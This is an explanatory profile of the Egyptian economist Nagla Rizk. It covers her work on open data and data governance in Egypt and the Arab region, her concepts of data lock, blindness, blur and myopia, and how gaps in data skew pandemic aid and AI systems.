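# Nagla Rizk on Data Governance, Open Data and Data Justice in Africa and the Arab Region

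## Who is Nagla Rizk, and how did she come to work on data and AI?

Nagla Rizk is an Egyptian economist who studies how digital technology affects development, mainly in Egypt and the wider Middle East and North Africa (MENA). She is professor of economics at the American University in Cairo and directs its Access to Knowledge for Development Center (A2K4D), which she founded in 2010. Since the mid-2010s, much of her work has examined who collects data, who may use it, and which people never appear in it. These questions predate the current wave of artificial intelligence (AI), but AI systems learn from data, so a group missing from a country's records is likely to be missing from what those systems learn.

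Rizk took her first two degrees in economics in Cairo and her doctorate at McMaster University in Canada, and has taught at Columbia, Yale Law School and the University of Toronto, according to her American University in Cairo biography. She treats data much as economists treat land or capital, as a resource that gives its owners power in a market. In *3.8 Data for Development with Nagla Rizk*, an episode of the London School of Economics podcast *Instant Coffee*, she called data "a mine". She insists on investing in people first, and explained in the episode why she distrusts spending on technology alone. Egypt invested heavily in its technology backbone in the 1990s and growth at times reached 7%, but on her account the extreme inequality that came with it led to the uprising of January 2011. Her account greatly simplifies a revolution that had many causes.

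### An adviser who criticises the state

Rizk has both studied the Egyptian government and worked for it. She wrote the national strategy for open source software (programs whose code anyone may read and change) that the government announced in 2014. In her entry in the directory of the A+ Alliance, a feminist technology coalition, she says her research also figured in the decision to regulate ride-hailing in 2017. She then contributed to Egypt's first national AI strategy and joined the technical secretariat of the National Council for Artificial Intelligence, the state body responsible for the strategy. Rizk dates the strategy to 2019, when the government set up the council, but the government published it in 2021. Her biographers call her a "main" or "major" contributor but do not say which parts she wrote. She has probably left the secretariat, since her profile at Harvard's Berkman Klein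 Center now describes that role in the past tense, although the organisers of a conference in November 2025 still listed her as a member.

Her government post did not keep her from criticising how the state handles data. In *Beyond Robots* (2024), a conversation with Rizk and the anthropologist Omer Shah published by Brandeis University, Rizk complained of "data lock", her term for data that a government or a large firm holds but keeps inaccessible or unusable. She said political will exists when large businesses that cooperate with the government stand to gain, while small businesses and citizens "have not been as lucky". *Governance of Data and Data-driven Technology* (2024), a working paper Rizk wrote with Tobias Schonwetter, a law professor at the University of Cape Town, is more specific. It points out that Egypt had no freedom of information law, that nobody had consulted civil society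 on the data protection law of 2020, and that this law did not cover the Central Bank. Rizk had helped make the case for regulating ride-hailing, but the paper's worst example of regulation is a 2019 Egyptian resolution on ride-hailing apps, which demanded payments that small local firms could not afford.

Because of this double role, Rizk is partly assessing her own work when she counts the AI strategy among Egypt's achievements, as she did in the Brandeis conversation. The role also makes her complaints about locked data more persuasive, because she is criticising a government that has given her a hearing. She criticises as a reformer who wants the state to publish more, consult more widely and legislate better, and she keeps its cooperation. In January 2026 the communications ministry was patron of the Responsible AI Cup, a contest her centre runs for small firms, as the American University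 in Cairo reported in *A2K4D Hosts the Inaugural Responsible AI Cup Awards Ceremony* (2026).

Rizk also leads the MENA data collection for the 2026 edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, which compares how countries govern AI. The region includes her own country, Egypt, where she helped write the government's AI policy. There is no sign that this overlap has distorted her work, but it is a reason to look for a second source when she writes about Egyptian AI policy.

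### From access to knowledge to responsible AI

Rizk came to data through her work on software and copyright. The access to knowledge movement, which lawyers and activists built up in the 2000s, holds that patents and copyright should not stop poorer countries from using and adding to the world's knowledge. Rizk was a founding member of the movement's Global Academy and named her centre after the movement. The 2014 open source strategy belongs to this phase of her work. The same argument applies to data, because government statistics are also knowledge, and the public that paid for them often cannot use them.

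In 2015, Rizk's centre and staff at Birzeit University in the West Bank began a first round of work on open data, according to the university's *Catalyzing the Creation of a Data Ecosystem*. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a public body that funds research in developing countries, paid for the work. The partnership gained a formal base in Cairo in January 2016, according to the State of Open Data timeline. This was the Middle East and North Africa (MENA) node of Open Data for Development, a global network that IDRC had created with the World Bank, Canada's foreign ministry and Britain's aid department.

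The node mostly coordinated and supported other people's projects. A2K4D's final report, *Open Data for Development (OD4D) Node Middle East and North Africa (MENA)* (2018), lists a map of soot in Cairo's air, which researchers estimated from land use in each area. A team in Beirut built a platform that gives health officials Lebanese cancer figures. The node also supported eight women at a summer camp on data skills. AI was already one of the node's tools before Rizk made it a subject of her work. In Tunisia, the group Innova ran language-processing software over 22,200 online items to find out how media in Algeria, Morocco and Tunisia portrayed gender.

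The team planned to study farm data in Sudan but got no favourable response from the several organisations and consultants it approached there, so it moved the money to its work on gender. The node ended up active in seven countries: Algeria, Egypt, Jordan, Lebanon, Morocco, Palestine and Tunisia. None of these is a Gulf state, nor are any of the five countries in IDRC's later project on AI. So when Rizk writes about "the region", her first-hand material tends to come from this smaller and poorer group, and most of all from Egypt. Birzeit took over as the regional hub in 2018.

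By then Rizk was moving towards AI through a second network, Open African Innovation Research, or Open AIR. Its six partners are the American University in Cairo, where A2K4D serves as the North African hub, South Africa's universities of Cape Town and Johannesburg, Kenya's Strathmore University, Nigeria's Institute of Advanced Legal Studies and Canada's University of Ottawa. Rizk led its metrics research, a search for alternative measures of African knowledge and innovation. In May 2018 she presented examples from this research and the open data projects at the AI for Good summit in Geneva. According to Open AIR, she asked how AI could benefit the whole world and not only the global north "or a powerful few".

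Within a year she had submitted a handbook chapter on AI and inequality and started a graduate course with AI and data among its main themes. Meanwhile, her centre reviewed eight countries' AI strategies to see which came closest to Egypt's needs, and had the communications minister's AI adviser give the keynote at a public forum. These contacts probably helped her join the drafting of Egypt's own strategy.

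On *Instant Coffee*, Rizk described her centre's research as "data for development that has evolved into governing responsible data and AI". The MENA Observatory on Responsible AI came out of this change. It is an online platform and network whose staff collect research in Arabic and English, hold webinars, and bring researchers together with officials, companies and civil society groups. The American University in Cairo reports in *Artificial Intelligence, Data and Platform Work* (2024) that the observatory launched on 4 February 2024, at the centre's fourteenth anniversary workshop. The Civic Tech Field Guide, an online directory, gives 2023 in its entry *MENA Observatory on Responsible AI*, but the team was still developing the platform then.

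IDRC, a Canadian public agency, has funded most of this work, at nearly every step from open data to AI. Its grant for the project that produced the observatory was 1.75 million Canadian dollars over 30 months, according to IDRC's *Governing responsible artificial intelligence and data in the Middle East and North Africa*. A further grant, described in IDRC's *MENA AI Observatory*, was 1.2 million over 36 months. IDRC also supported the Open AIR study behind the 2024 working paper, and it supports the feminist AI network whose regional hub Rizk leads. Other funders include the Ford Foundation, which supported research on new forms of work. Rizk's vocabulary has changed along with the titles of IDRC's programmes. It is hard to tell from outside whether she followed the funder or the funder followed researchers like her, though it was probably some of both.

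The observatory's public record consists mostly of activities. The Paris Peace Forum chose it as one of 50 projects, out of 770 submissions, to be presented at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The American University in Cairo, in *A2K4D's MENA Observatory on Responsible AI Pioneers Ethical AI in the Region* (2025), treats this selection as proof of effectiveness. That goes too far, because the achievements the Forum lists in *MENA Observatory on Responsible AI* (2025) are webinars, publications, videos and conference appearances, with no changes to law or policy. The Responsible AI Cup comes closer to practice. It drew 41 submissions, which the organisers assessed on criteria such as privacy, fairness and human oversight.

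### Four terms, and which of them are hers

Writers on this subject use four similar-sounding terms with different meanings. Data governance, the broadest, covers the laws, institutions and practices that determine who may collect, share and use data and how they must protect it. For example, when a pharmacy records a customer's prescriptions, data governance determines how long it may keep the record, whether an insurer may see it, and whom the customer can complain to. Rizk uses the term often. She and Schonwetter put governance in the title of their 2024 paper and treat regulation as its core.

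Open data is data that anyone may legally use and reuse, in a form that software can read. If a city publishes its bus timetable as a spreadsheet and permits reuse, the timetable is open data, and any programmer can build a travel app with it. A scanned picture of the same timetable on the city's website is public but not open in this sense. Rizk uses this term herself too, and open data was the main subject of her node.

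Rizk keeps more distance from the term "data sovereignty", which means a state's claim to control the data that people and firms generate or process on its territory. For example, if a foreign ride-hailing company records every trip its drivers make in Cairo, a government that asserts data sovereignty will say that Egyptian law governs those records, wherever the company has its headquarters. Some writers extend the claim to communities, such as indigenous peoples who want a say over research about themselves. Rizk and Schonwetter take their definition from UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development. They use the phrase only once in their own voice, in a passage on intellectual property, and then immediately say that regulation must make data easier to share and reuse.

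*Data justice* (Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero, 2022) describes the concept as a way of studying society's growing reliance on data by putting social justice first and looking beyond digital rights. Masaar, an Egyptian group working on technology and law, defines it in *Towards a More Equitable Digital Future* as fairness in how people are represented, made visible and treated on the basis of the data they produce. For example, a bank that scores loan applicants by their phone records might turn down a woman who has no record of her own because she shares her husband's phone. The outcome is unfair, but a privacy law gives her little to complain of because nobody has leaked her data or broken into her account.

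That example is close to Rizk's concerns, but she hardly uses the phrase "data justice." In the 2024 paper it appears only where she and Schonwetter describe a working group of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative. Rizk once belonged to that group, and its data justice project produced a guide for policymakers, but she is not among the guide's named writers or project leaders. Leslie, Katell and colleagues built the guide, *Data Justice in Practice* (2022), on six "pillars": power, equity, access, identity, participation and knowledge.

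Rizk describes her approach with the words "inclusion", "responsible" and, more recently, "feminist". Carver (2026) reports in *Redesigning the Algorithm* that she spoke to the university's interviewer of "fairness, justice and inclusion", and said that women who are invisible in the data "will be invisible in the policy". That is a data justice argument, though she did not call it one. "Data justice" is therefore a fair outside description of her position, but it leaves out her concern as an economist for start-ups that cannot get market data, which worries her as much as citizens being missed by the statistics. She has coined the terms "data blindness", "data blur" and "data myopia" to discuss those missing people.

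### Her texts on data

Rizk's published work on data rests on a few texts. The first is the chapter on the Middle East and North Africa in *The State of Open Data* (2019), which appeared just after the node's Cairo years and which she lists among her authored works. It deals with scattered open data initiatives and the scarcity of data. The second, "Artificial Intelligence and Inequality in the Middle East", came out in the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* in 2020. Rizk wrote it alone and submitted it early in 2019. It matters most for its vocabulary, since she and Schonwetter quote its definitions of data lock and data blur in 2024. Her main concepts were therefore in place well before ChatGPT made AI a popular subject, and her later texts mostly apply them to new cases.

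She also does field research. In 2022 she and colleagues published ratings of Egyptian gig-work platforms for Fairwork, an Oxford-led project that scores such companies on pay, conditions and contracts. Her working paper with Schonwetter came out in August 2024 and grew out of a 2022 Open AIR study. It reviews existing literature and maps regulators and rules, so it contains little new evidence apart from what it takes from Fairwork.

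The rest consists of interviews and talks. *Instant Coffee* recorded Rizk around the time of the observatory's launch, and the Brandeis conversation appeared in March 2024. In February 2025, around the Paris summit, she gave interviews to France 24 and Al Arabiya. Since then, her talks have focused mainly on women's work. *Women, AI and Work in the ME & Africa* (Rizk, 2025) summarises her November 2025 keynote on the subject. In the interview with Carver, published in March 2026, she argued that ride-hailing apps' bonuses for long hours penalise women who also care for a family.

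## How open and usable is data in Egypt and the Arab region?

Rizk gives her fullest answer to this question in *Middle East and North Africa* (2019), a chapter she wrote with Nancy Salem and Stefanie Felsberger, two researchers at her centre. The three argue that counting how many important datasets a government has released, the usual measure of open data, can hide how little usable data there is. A government can release a dataset once, get credit for it in an international ranking and never update it. People who have nothing better then keep using it long after it is out of date.

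The proposed remedy is to follow data through its whole life cycle. Someone has to collect the data (production), and others have to be able to get it (access) and have the skills, money and technology to work with it (use). The chapter adds feedback, a way for users to report that a dataset is wrong or out of date, or to request one that does not exist.

Lebanon's official poverty figures, discussed in *Microdata collection and openness in the Middle East and North Africa* (Ekhator-Mobayode and Hoogeveen, 2022), fit this scheme well. At the production stage, the household survey behind the figures dates from 2011. At the access stage, outsiders can see summary figures but not the microdata, the anonymised answers of individual households. Use is limited because a charity cannot work out from a national poverty rate which villages are poorest, and the rate describes Lebanon before its economic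 decline. If feedback worked, complaints from such users would lead to a new survey, or at least to a warning on the old numbers. Lebanon nevertheless earned 45 points out of 100 for its poverty statistics in the Open Data Inventory, an international index. Oman got full marks in the same category while giving the public no access to its household surveys.

### What the scores measure

The most quoted figure in the 2019 chapter is an estimate that only 1.48% of data in the Arab world is open. Rizk and her co-authors took it from a data expert, Hatem Ben Yacoub, who derived it from 2015 figures in the Open Data Barometer, an index run by the World Wide Web Foundation. According to the same figures, 71% of the government information surveyed was online, but its format or licence kept most of it from counting as open.

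The 1.48% covers only a fixed list of datasets that the Barometer's researchers check in each country, such as the census, the budget and the company register. In the 2017 edition, the list had 15 datasets per country. If the earlier list was equally long, 1.48% would mean two open datasets across nine countries.

Rizk was still quoting the figure on *Instant Coffee* in about 2024, as "an older statistic, but indicative". The next results she could have used were worse, so she was not exaggerating. *Middle East and North Africa*, the Open Data Barometer's 2017 regional report, examined 180 datasets in 12 countries, including Israel, and found that none was truly open. Egypt scored 14 out of 100 and came 85th in the world. The score combines how ready a government is to publish data, what it has published and what effect the data has had. Neither edition can show what has changed since, and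 it is a little odd that Rizk relies on a 2015 dataset when she warns against using datasets past their expiry date.

The chapter's scores for individual Egyptian datasets come from the Global Open Data Index, in which volunteers score a list of government datasets by how many tests of openness each one passes. Egypt got 60% for national statistics, which does not mean that it published 60% of them, and 45% for legislation. It got 0% for procurement tenders, the company register, pollutant emissions, location data and water quality. Egypt's overall score fell from 25% in Open Knowledge's *Egypt 25% open* (2014) to 22% in its *Egypt 22% open* (2015). The scores depend heavily on which volunteers take part, and Ben Yacoub, the source of the 1.48%, called the 2015 edition a failure.

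Open Data Watch's Open Data Inventory (ODIN) covers only official statistics. Under the *ODIN 2022/23 Methodology Guide* (2022), assessors check whether a national statistics office publishes figures in 22 social, economic and environmental categories and whether anyone may download and reuse them. They do not require microdata. This is why the region does so badly in the Barometer but fairly well in the inventory, where it was about level with South Asia and Latin America in the 2018/19 edition.

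Ekhator-Mobayode and Hoogeveen, both on the World Bank's staff, ran a harder test. In 2021 they and their team searched official websites in 20 countries, as ordinary users would, for seven core kinds of microdata, or 140 datasets in total. They found evidence that statisticians had recently collected 83 of them. They could get 23 from national websites, and 34 in all once they included international data libraries. The other 106 included 57 that had apparently not been collected in the period and 49 that existed but were closed. The team was lenient about dates, counting a survey from 2014 as recent.

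This is the best independent support for the 2019 chapter's argument. Even if every government in the region had opened all its files, about two-fifths of the basic data would still have been missing. Egypt is better placed than most because it had collected six of the seven kinds of data. Its problem is mainly access. Researchers could get its 2014 health survey and 2019 labour force survey from external libraries.

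More recently, Egypt's score for budget transparency also rose, from 43 out of 100 in the International Budget Partnership's *Open Budget Survey 2021* to 49 and then 59, according to Amwal Al Ghad's *Egypt's budget transparency score rises in 2025 Open Budget Survey*. On the survey's scale, a score of 61 means a government probably publishes enough for an informed public debate about its budget. The score is based on whether eight budget documents are online, timely and complete, so it is weak evidence of how open the state's other data is.

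### How a state locks its data

Rizk's term "data lock" includes secrecy, but Rizk and Schonwetter also call data locked when its owner stops updating it, does not disclose how staff collected it, or restricts reuse with cumbersome rules and licences.

File formats are the mildest barrier to using data. On *Instant Coffee*, Rizk said that until recently "a good part" of the output of Egypt's statistics agency, the Central Agency for Public Mobilization and Statistics (CAPMAS), came as PDFs. Analysts must extract or retype the numbers in a PDF before they can use them. CAPMAS also published some spreadsheets, which Open Knowledge's volunteers had already found in 2015.

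A licence can restrict the reuse of data even when the format is usable. In the same year, the volunteers found Egypt's election results available as spreadsheets, but the High Election Commission claimed ownership and set restrictive terms, so a programmer could open the file but had no right to build anything with it. Undisclosed methods can also make data hard to interpret. If unemployment falls and nobody outside the agency knows how it defines an unemployed person, users cannot tell whether more people have jobs or the agency has changed its definition.

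According to Masaar's *Egypt's Open Data Policy*, a 1960 law and a 1964 presidential decree give CAPMAS a monopoly on publishing official statistics, which slows their release and keeps alternative sources from emerging. Masaar also points to the 2015 anti-terrorism law, under which people risk heavy fines for publishing news of terrorist operations that contradicts official statements. This gives researchers good reason to avoid using data on security matters.

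A freedom of information law would help, because it lets people demand data that officials have not chosen to publish. Rizk and Schonwetter count such laws in three of the region's 22 countries (Tunisia, Lebanon and Jordan) and mention separately that Morocco has had trouble implementing its 2018 law. Palestine has only a draft. Egypt has no such law, even though Article 68 of its 2014 constitution makes information the property of the people and requires the state to regulate access by law. But a law may achieve little on its own. Jordan has had one since 2007, yet it scored 13 in the 2017 Barometer, one point below Egypt.

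The lack of open data probably has a considerable economic cost. Ekhator-Mobayode and Hoogeveen cite a 2020 World Bank study in which Arezki and colleagues estimated that a lack of data transparency had cost the region between 7 and 14% of income per person. Governments that don't publish data tend to have other failings that also hold back growth, so the estimate is best read as a rough order of magnitude. A smaller example that is easier to trust is Djibouti's 2017 household survey, which was downloaded 2,078 times in the 20 months after the World Bank put it online, at almost no extra cost. Lenders also seem to value openness. Research on middle-income countries links following an international standard for publishing economic data with borrowing costs half a percentage point lower. None of these figures is for Egypt alone.

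### What Rizk's centre and its partners built

Where official data was missing, A2K4D and its partners tried to produce some of their own. The most ambitious attempt was a study of Cairo's Ring Road, the busiest road in the city. Much of the transport on it is informal and therefore absent from official plans. A2K4D says the team divided the road into 20 segments and combined data from Google Traffic, images of the roadside and population figures from CAPMAS. They found hardly any proper stops or transport hubs. Nearby residents had made up for this with informal waiting areas and staircases leading straight up to the motorway.

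The team also noticed that two of the segments with the most accidents had few of these informal stops and staircases. They suggested that the stops slow traffic and so make some stretches safer, but 20 segments that differ in many other ways are too few to establish this. If it is true, it would be useful for planners to know, since they would otherwise be inclined to demolish home-made staircases on a motorway.

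For the air-quality map, researchers drove around Greater Cairo between May and August 2017 in a car fitted with a soot sensor and a phone that recorded its position. They covered each route six to nine times, then used data on land use and population density to estimate soot levels for the whole city in squares of 50 by 50 metres. The estimated average was 14 micrograms per cubic metre. Ramses Square, in front of the main railway station, had the highest level, and levels around railway stations were about four times the average. The solar data platform, a simpler project, was an online repository where installers, suppliers and distributors could share information on energy projects in Egypt and find one another.

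It is unclear whether any of these projects is still in use. *An Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Strategies in Egypt* (2026), by the Egyptian rights group the Association for Freedom of Thought and Expression, mentions the Ring Road and solar work, but only as pilot projects, and it cites the 2019 chapter as its source. The precedents are discouraging. The Open Data Institute and Open Knowledge, two international organisations, set up branches in Cairo, Dubai, Riyadh and Morocco between 2013 and 2015, and by 2019 these appeared to be inactive. A soot map made from one summer's readings also becomes less accurate every year unless somebody drives the routes again. The projects showed that outsiders can fill a gap in the data once, but keeping it filled takes a permanent budget like a statistics agency's, which a research grant does not provide.

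### Innovation before accountability

In many countries, campaigners wanted open data so that citizens could check what their governments were doing. Rizk and her co-authors observed that in the Arab region its promoters talked mostly about start-ups, jobs and better services. They did so for practical reasons, because the region's median age was 22, youth unemployment was high, and governments wanted a digital economy after a decade of unrest. Talk of innovation also attracted people who would not have come to a meeting about transparency. Rizk and her co-authors admit that this approach does not necessarily involve asking for fully open data, and in 2019 they thought it too early to judge its long-term effect.

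In 2017, the Barometer's researchers found that the least accessible datasets were land ownership, government spending and company registers, which a journalist would need to trace corruption. The researchers blamed weak pressure from civil society, and said the United Arab Emirates understood the economic potential of open data but seemed less interested in using it to hold the government to account. Egypt's scores of 60% for statistics and 0% for procurement fit the same pattern.

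But not every country fits this pattern. Tunisia went further than most towards accountability. It joined the Open Government Partnership, an international group of reforming governments, in 2014, and published its oil and gas contracts in a form that software can read. Yet it too scored 0% for procurement tenders in the Global Open Data Index, while Kuwait, Oman and Qatar each scored 45%. This may be because companies want to see tenders as much as activists do, so a government with no interest in public scrutiny may still publish them.

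In Egypt, promoting open data as a source of innovation probably won support, and researchers who wanted to work with ministries in the late 2010s may have had no realistic alternative. A campaign for open contracts would probably not have got any further. But this approach also let officials embrace open data without accepting any new oversight, which is largely what they did in 2025.

### Egypt's Open Data Policy

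Egypt's National Council for Artificial Intelligence, whose technical secretariat Rizk had joined, announced the country's first comprehensive Open Data Policy on 3 September 2025. The International Science Council (2026) confirms the month and year, and Amwal Al Ghad's *Egypt adopts Open Data Policy to boost transparency, digital economy* reports that the policy had taken effect in August. The communications ministry drafted the policy as a temporary framework until Egypt passes a data governance law.

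Under the policy, every government body must appoint an open data officer to identify datasets that are not sensitive and prepare them for release. A joint committee reviews the datasets, and a single national portal, data.gov.eg, is to publish them in formats that software can read. A new Egyptian Data Governance Authority will take over supervision once it is established by law. If implemented, the policy would address several of Rizk's complaints, especially those about formats and scattered publication. The government says businesses, academics and citizens will be able to reuse public data, and that this will increase trust and innovation.

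Masaar criticizes the government for not systematically consulting civil society, universities or journalists during the drafting. The exemptions for national security and for information covered by contracts are so loosely worded that officials could use them to withhold ordinary economic or environmental data. Agencies do not have to publish procurement contracts, may charge fees with no set ceiling, and need only update data at an "appropriate" time. If an agency refuses a request, the requester cannot appeal to an independent body or a court. Masaar also complained that the data protection law still had no implementing regulations, but the government issued them in November 2025.

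The policy mostly addresses the access stage of the life cycle in the 2019 chapter. It does little to make agencies collect new data, and the feedback stage is very weak because there are no deadlines or appeals. Masaar wants the future authority to fix this. Masaar's *Proposed Foundational Principles for the Egyptian Data Governance Authority (EDGA)* calls for a body with its own budget, power to order publication, and a board on which the government holds at most a fifth of the seats. Under the current policy, Masaar expects the authority to be an extension of the AI council.

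The government has so far offered only weak evidence that the policy is working. In December 2025 Amr Talaat, then communications minister, named the policy as one reason Egypt had risen from 69th to 22nd in a World Bank index of digital government, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Jumps 47 Places in World Bank's Digital Government Index* (2025). The policy was then about four months old. The index is based mainly on digital systems and online services, so a country can rise in it without releasing any datasets.

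Progress since then has been slow. In 2026, under a new minister, Raafat Hindi, the council "endorsed the activation" of the policy and set up a temporary committee on access to data, according to Cairo Governorate. The policy was already in force, so the need to activate it suggests that little had happened in the meantime. The argument for the policy had not changed. MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Launches 2025–2030 AI Strategy and Open Data Policy* presents the data as "raw material" for start-ups and developers.

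Masaar described the portal as still under development. This would not be Egypt's first attempt, because Rizk and Schonwetter had already listed Egypt in 2024 among the countries with a national open data portal. AFTE wrote in July 2026 that most government data had not been digitised, and that algorithms could not readily process much of what was available. It also reads the policy as ruling out any release until Egypt has both the data governance law and its regulations. If that reading is correct, agencies cannot publish data on the portal yet, even if it is ready.

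## How do gaps in data lead to unfair policies and AI systems?

Publishing all of the Egyptian government's data would do little for people who appear in none of it. In her chapter on the Middle East in *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* (edited by Dubber, Pasquale and Das, 2020), Rizk uses three terms for the ways official data misses people: data blindness, data blur and data myopia. Wright (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inequality in the Middle East*, summarises the chapter as arguing that the region's governments have put economic growth and technology ahead of education, social services and political participation. Whether AI deepens the resulting inequality or helps small firms enter markets depends heavily on the data.

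### Three ways to miss people

Data blindness is the absence of whole groups from the data that policy relies on. Rizk's examples on Instant Coffee include people in informal housing, farm and domestic workers, and people who work off the books for registered companies. A ministry that plans from a list of insured employees will leave out a woman who cleans flats for cash.

Data blur affects people who are in the data, when an agency has collected the detail but publishes only a total or an average. Rizk's article *Covid-19 and the need for new approaches to capture informality in Egypt* (2020), in her business school's magazine, *Business Forward*, gives figures that illustrate this. Official unemployment was 9%, but it was 22% among women and 31% among young people, which an official who had only the total rate could not have known. Blur is easy to fix, because the agency already has the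 answers and only needs to publish them by sex and age. This would not fix data blindness, because if a woman who sews at home for money says in a survey that she is a housewife, statisticians will place her outside the labour force, and she will be missing from the women's rate too.

Data myopia, as Rizk and Schonwetter describe it, is a method of judging a complex situation from the top down and along a single dimension. Rizk said on the podcast that on the eve of the 2011 uprisings, Egypt's economy was growing at 5.1% and Tunisia's at 3.5%, and that anyone who looked only at growth would have thought both countries were doing well. She did not use the word "myopia" there, but the example fits. GDP measures what an economy produces, so even a finer breakdown by industry would not show who was poor. To find that out, a government has to ask households about their incomes. Rizk wants figures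 on poverty, income distribution and regional inequality to accompany growth rates. The example is a good warning against relying on one number, though the extra figures might not have predicted the uprisings either.

These faults often occur together. Wright gives the example of remote rural communities with little internet access. The state collects data in better-connected places nearby and treats it as describing the whole area. The remote villages are missing from the data (blindness), and a regional average then hides their absence (blur).

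### The 500-pound payment

Rizk's main example of how data gaps affect policy is the Egyptian government's payments to informal workers in 2020, when the pandemic had stopped many of them from working. Each worker was to get 500 Egyptian pounds a month for three months. In the Business Forward article and on the podcast, Rizk said the scheme targeted 2.5 million people, or 12.5% of an estimated 20 million informal workers.

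Both numbers are uncertain. Ahram Online reported in April 2020 that about 1.9 million people had registered and that some 500,000 applications had not met the requirements. CairoScene's *Ministry of Manpower Issue Irregular Workers with Free ATM cards* put the number of workers due to receive cards for the later instalments at 1.5 million, which is 7.5% of Rizk's 20 million. The ministry estimated that there were between 10 and 11 million "irregular workers", according to The National (2023), and 1.5 million is about 14 or 15% of that. The ministry's category is probably narrower than Rizk's, which covers everyone without a contract and social insurance. On any of these figures, the scheme missed most informal workers, though some of them may not have needed the money.

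Rizk then describes the conditions applicants had to meet. An applicant's identity card had to describe her work as irregular. A card that said "no work" disqualified her, and the card of a woman who had only ever cleaned other people's homes would probably say that. She also had to apply online, in a country where some people cannot read and where, Rizk says in the Rizk and Shah interview, the digital divide is widest for women and marginalised people. The form asked for her occupation and listed trades such as carpenter and welder, but not domestic helper, carer or cleaner. This is the most striking of the filters because Egypt's social insurance law had already extended legal cover to domestic workers, according to *Social Protection in Action* (2022), so the officials who designed the form could have taken the category from that law.

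Rizk's account of the last filter, the cash machine, needs correcting. Workers collected the first instalment at post offices, schools and branches of the Agricultural Bank. The ministry issued free cards for the second and third instalments. A woman who had never used a cash machine might still have struggled with one, but she did not need a bank account and had probably already received her first 500 pounds.

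Other state support had similar conditions. Families living on borrowed electricity in slums had no utility bill to show, and neither did separated women whose homes were still in an absent husband's name. Takaful, the main cash transfer programme, was for households with children in school, so a childless woman living alone did not qualify.

Only some of these are faults in the data. The identity card and the list of trades are clear cases of blindness. (Rizk's article discusses the list under "data blur", but the form left the cleaners out entirely rather than hiding them in an average.) The online form and the cash machine are barriers to access that would have kept people out even if the state's register had been perfect. Takaful's rule about children is a policy choice. Rizk does not break down the recipients by sex, so we cannot say how many women each filter excluded.

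She also says that the case involved "nothing AI", so it can't show that an algorithm treated anyone unfairly, but it does show how biased training data can come about. Suppose the ministry later used its 2020 records to train a model that predicts which applicants need help. The approved applications would include many carpenters and no cleaners, so the model would learn to give high scores to carpenters but not to cleaners. Unlike a clerk, who can notice the mistake when meeting a cleaner, the model would repeat it with every applicant until somebody checked its results by occupation and sex. This is a plausible risk, but Rizk offers no evidence that the ministry has built such a system.

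The government tried to fill the gap in 2021 by offering free insurance and access to welfare programmes to workers who registered as irregularly employed on their identity cards, as PBS SoCal's *Egypt wants to register millions of gig workers for state insurance aid* describes. But the register has stayed small. Amwal Al Ghad reports that a later Labour Day grant of 1,500 pounds, for workers in the ministry's database, went to 236,849 people. That is just over 2% of the ministry's estimate of irregular workers.

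### From the data to the algorithm

*The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development* (2021) offers better evidence that missing data harms AI systems. It reviews tests of object-recognition software trained on ImageNet and OpenImages, two large collections of mostly American and European photographs. The software was worse at identifying bridegrooms in photographs from Ethiopia and Pakistan than in photographs from the United States, because it had been trained on too few examples of grooms from those two countries. This is data blindness in Rizk's sense, and training the software on more varied photographs would be a sensible remedy.

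Rizk adds that such errors grow over time because algorithms keep training themselves. This can happen when a company sees the outcomes of only some of its decisions. For example, if a lender's software rejects applicants from a poor neighbourhood, the lender never finds out which of them would have repaid. The next version of the software learns only from the loans that were made, so its training data contains no evidence that the rejections were mistaken. If a company learns the true outcome for everyone, the error can shrink instead.

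In her A+ Alliance profile, Rizk describes a chain from data to algorithms to policymaking in which women are under-represented or absent at each stage. Her main example for algorithms is the bonus that ride-hailing algorithms award for long hours, which women with a family to look after tend to miss. Carver reports that some of these women make up the difference by driving at odd hours when fares surge, which can be dangerous in remote areas with a poor phone signal.

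An app can disadvantage people with caring responsibilities even when its data is accurate. For example, it might pay a bonus to anyone who drives at least 50 hours a week. A driver who does 55 hours gets the bonus, but one who does 30 because she collects her children from school does not. A man who cares for a sick parent could lose out in the same way. More data about these drivers wouldn't change the result, because the company has chosen to reward long hours. It would have to change the rule, perhaps by paying a bonus per completed trip, and it may be reluctant to do so because long shifts keep cars available.

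Rizk's general account of bias, in which faulty data feeds into algorithms, makes this difference easy to overlook. Better data would help to prove the unfairness but would not remove it. Without pay records broken down by sex, for example, nobody can show that women earn less per hour.

The evidence for the case is still thin. Carver attributes the case to the hub's research on gig work and earlier research on women drivers in Egypt, but gives no figures for how many women drive, how large the bonuses are or how often women miss them. In her first article, she wrote that bonuses based on hours "automatically" discriminate against women. In the later version, *Balancing Bias in Feminist AI* (Carver, 2026), she writes more cautiously that they "can penalize" women. The claim about care work has independent support. In the Economic Research Forum's *COVID-19 Monitor* (2022), married women in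 Egypt with school-age children reported that their care work increased between February and June 2021, even though more children were going back to school.

### Three stock examples

Carver's first article, from March 2026, also repeats three well-known stories about sexist AI without giving sources. One is that women make up 36% of Google image results for "doctor" and 96% for "domestic helper". Search results change with time and place. Arab News wrote that searches for chief executives had produced pictures of men "until recently". The 36% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of doctors are women. The later article drops the percentages.

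The Amazon story is mostly sound. Reuters reported in 2018 that the company had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool after finding that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's". However, Amazon said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

The Apple Card story is misleading. In 2019 a few well-known men in the technology industry complained that the card gave them 10 or 20 times as much credit as their wives. New York's Department of Financial Services investigated and reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination against women by Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card, though it criticised the bank's customer service and transparency. Couples who shared their money had expected equal limits, but the bank looked at each person's individual credit history. In a later article, Carver drops Apple's name but still attributes the difference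 to algorithmic bias.

The regulator's finding supports Rizk's argument about data more than the original story does, because a wife may have little credit history of her own if the family's accounts are in her husband's name.

### What Rizk and her partners have tried

On the podcast in May 2024, Rizk said her centre was working to include gig workers in Egypt's labour market survey. If interviewers ask whether a person found work through an app, the government can fill this data gap by estimating how many such workers there are and what they earn. Rizk did not describe the questions or say when the survey would include them. Since gig workers are a small part of the labour force, the survey would need a large sample to produce reliable estimates for the women among them.

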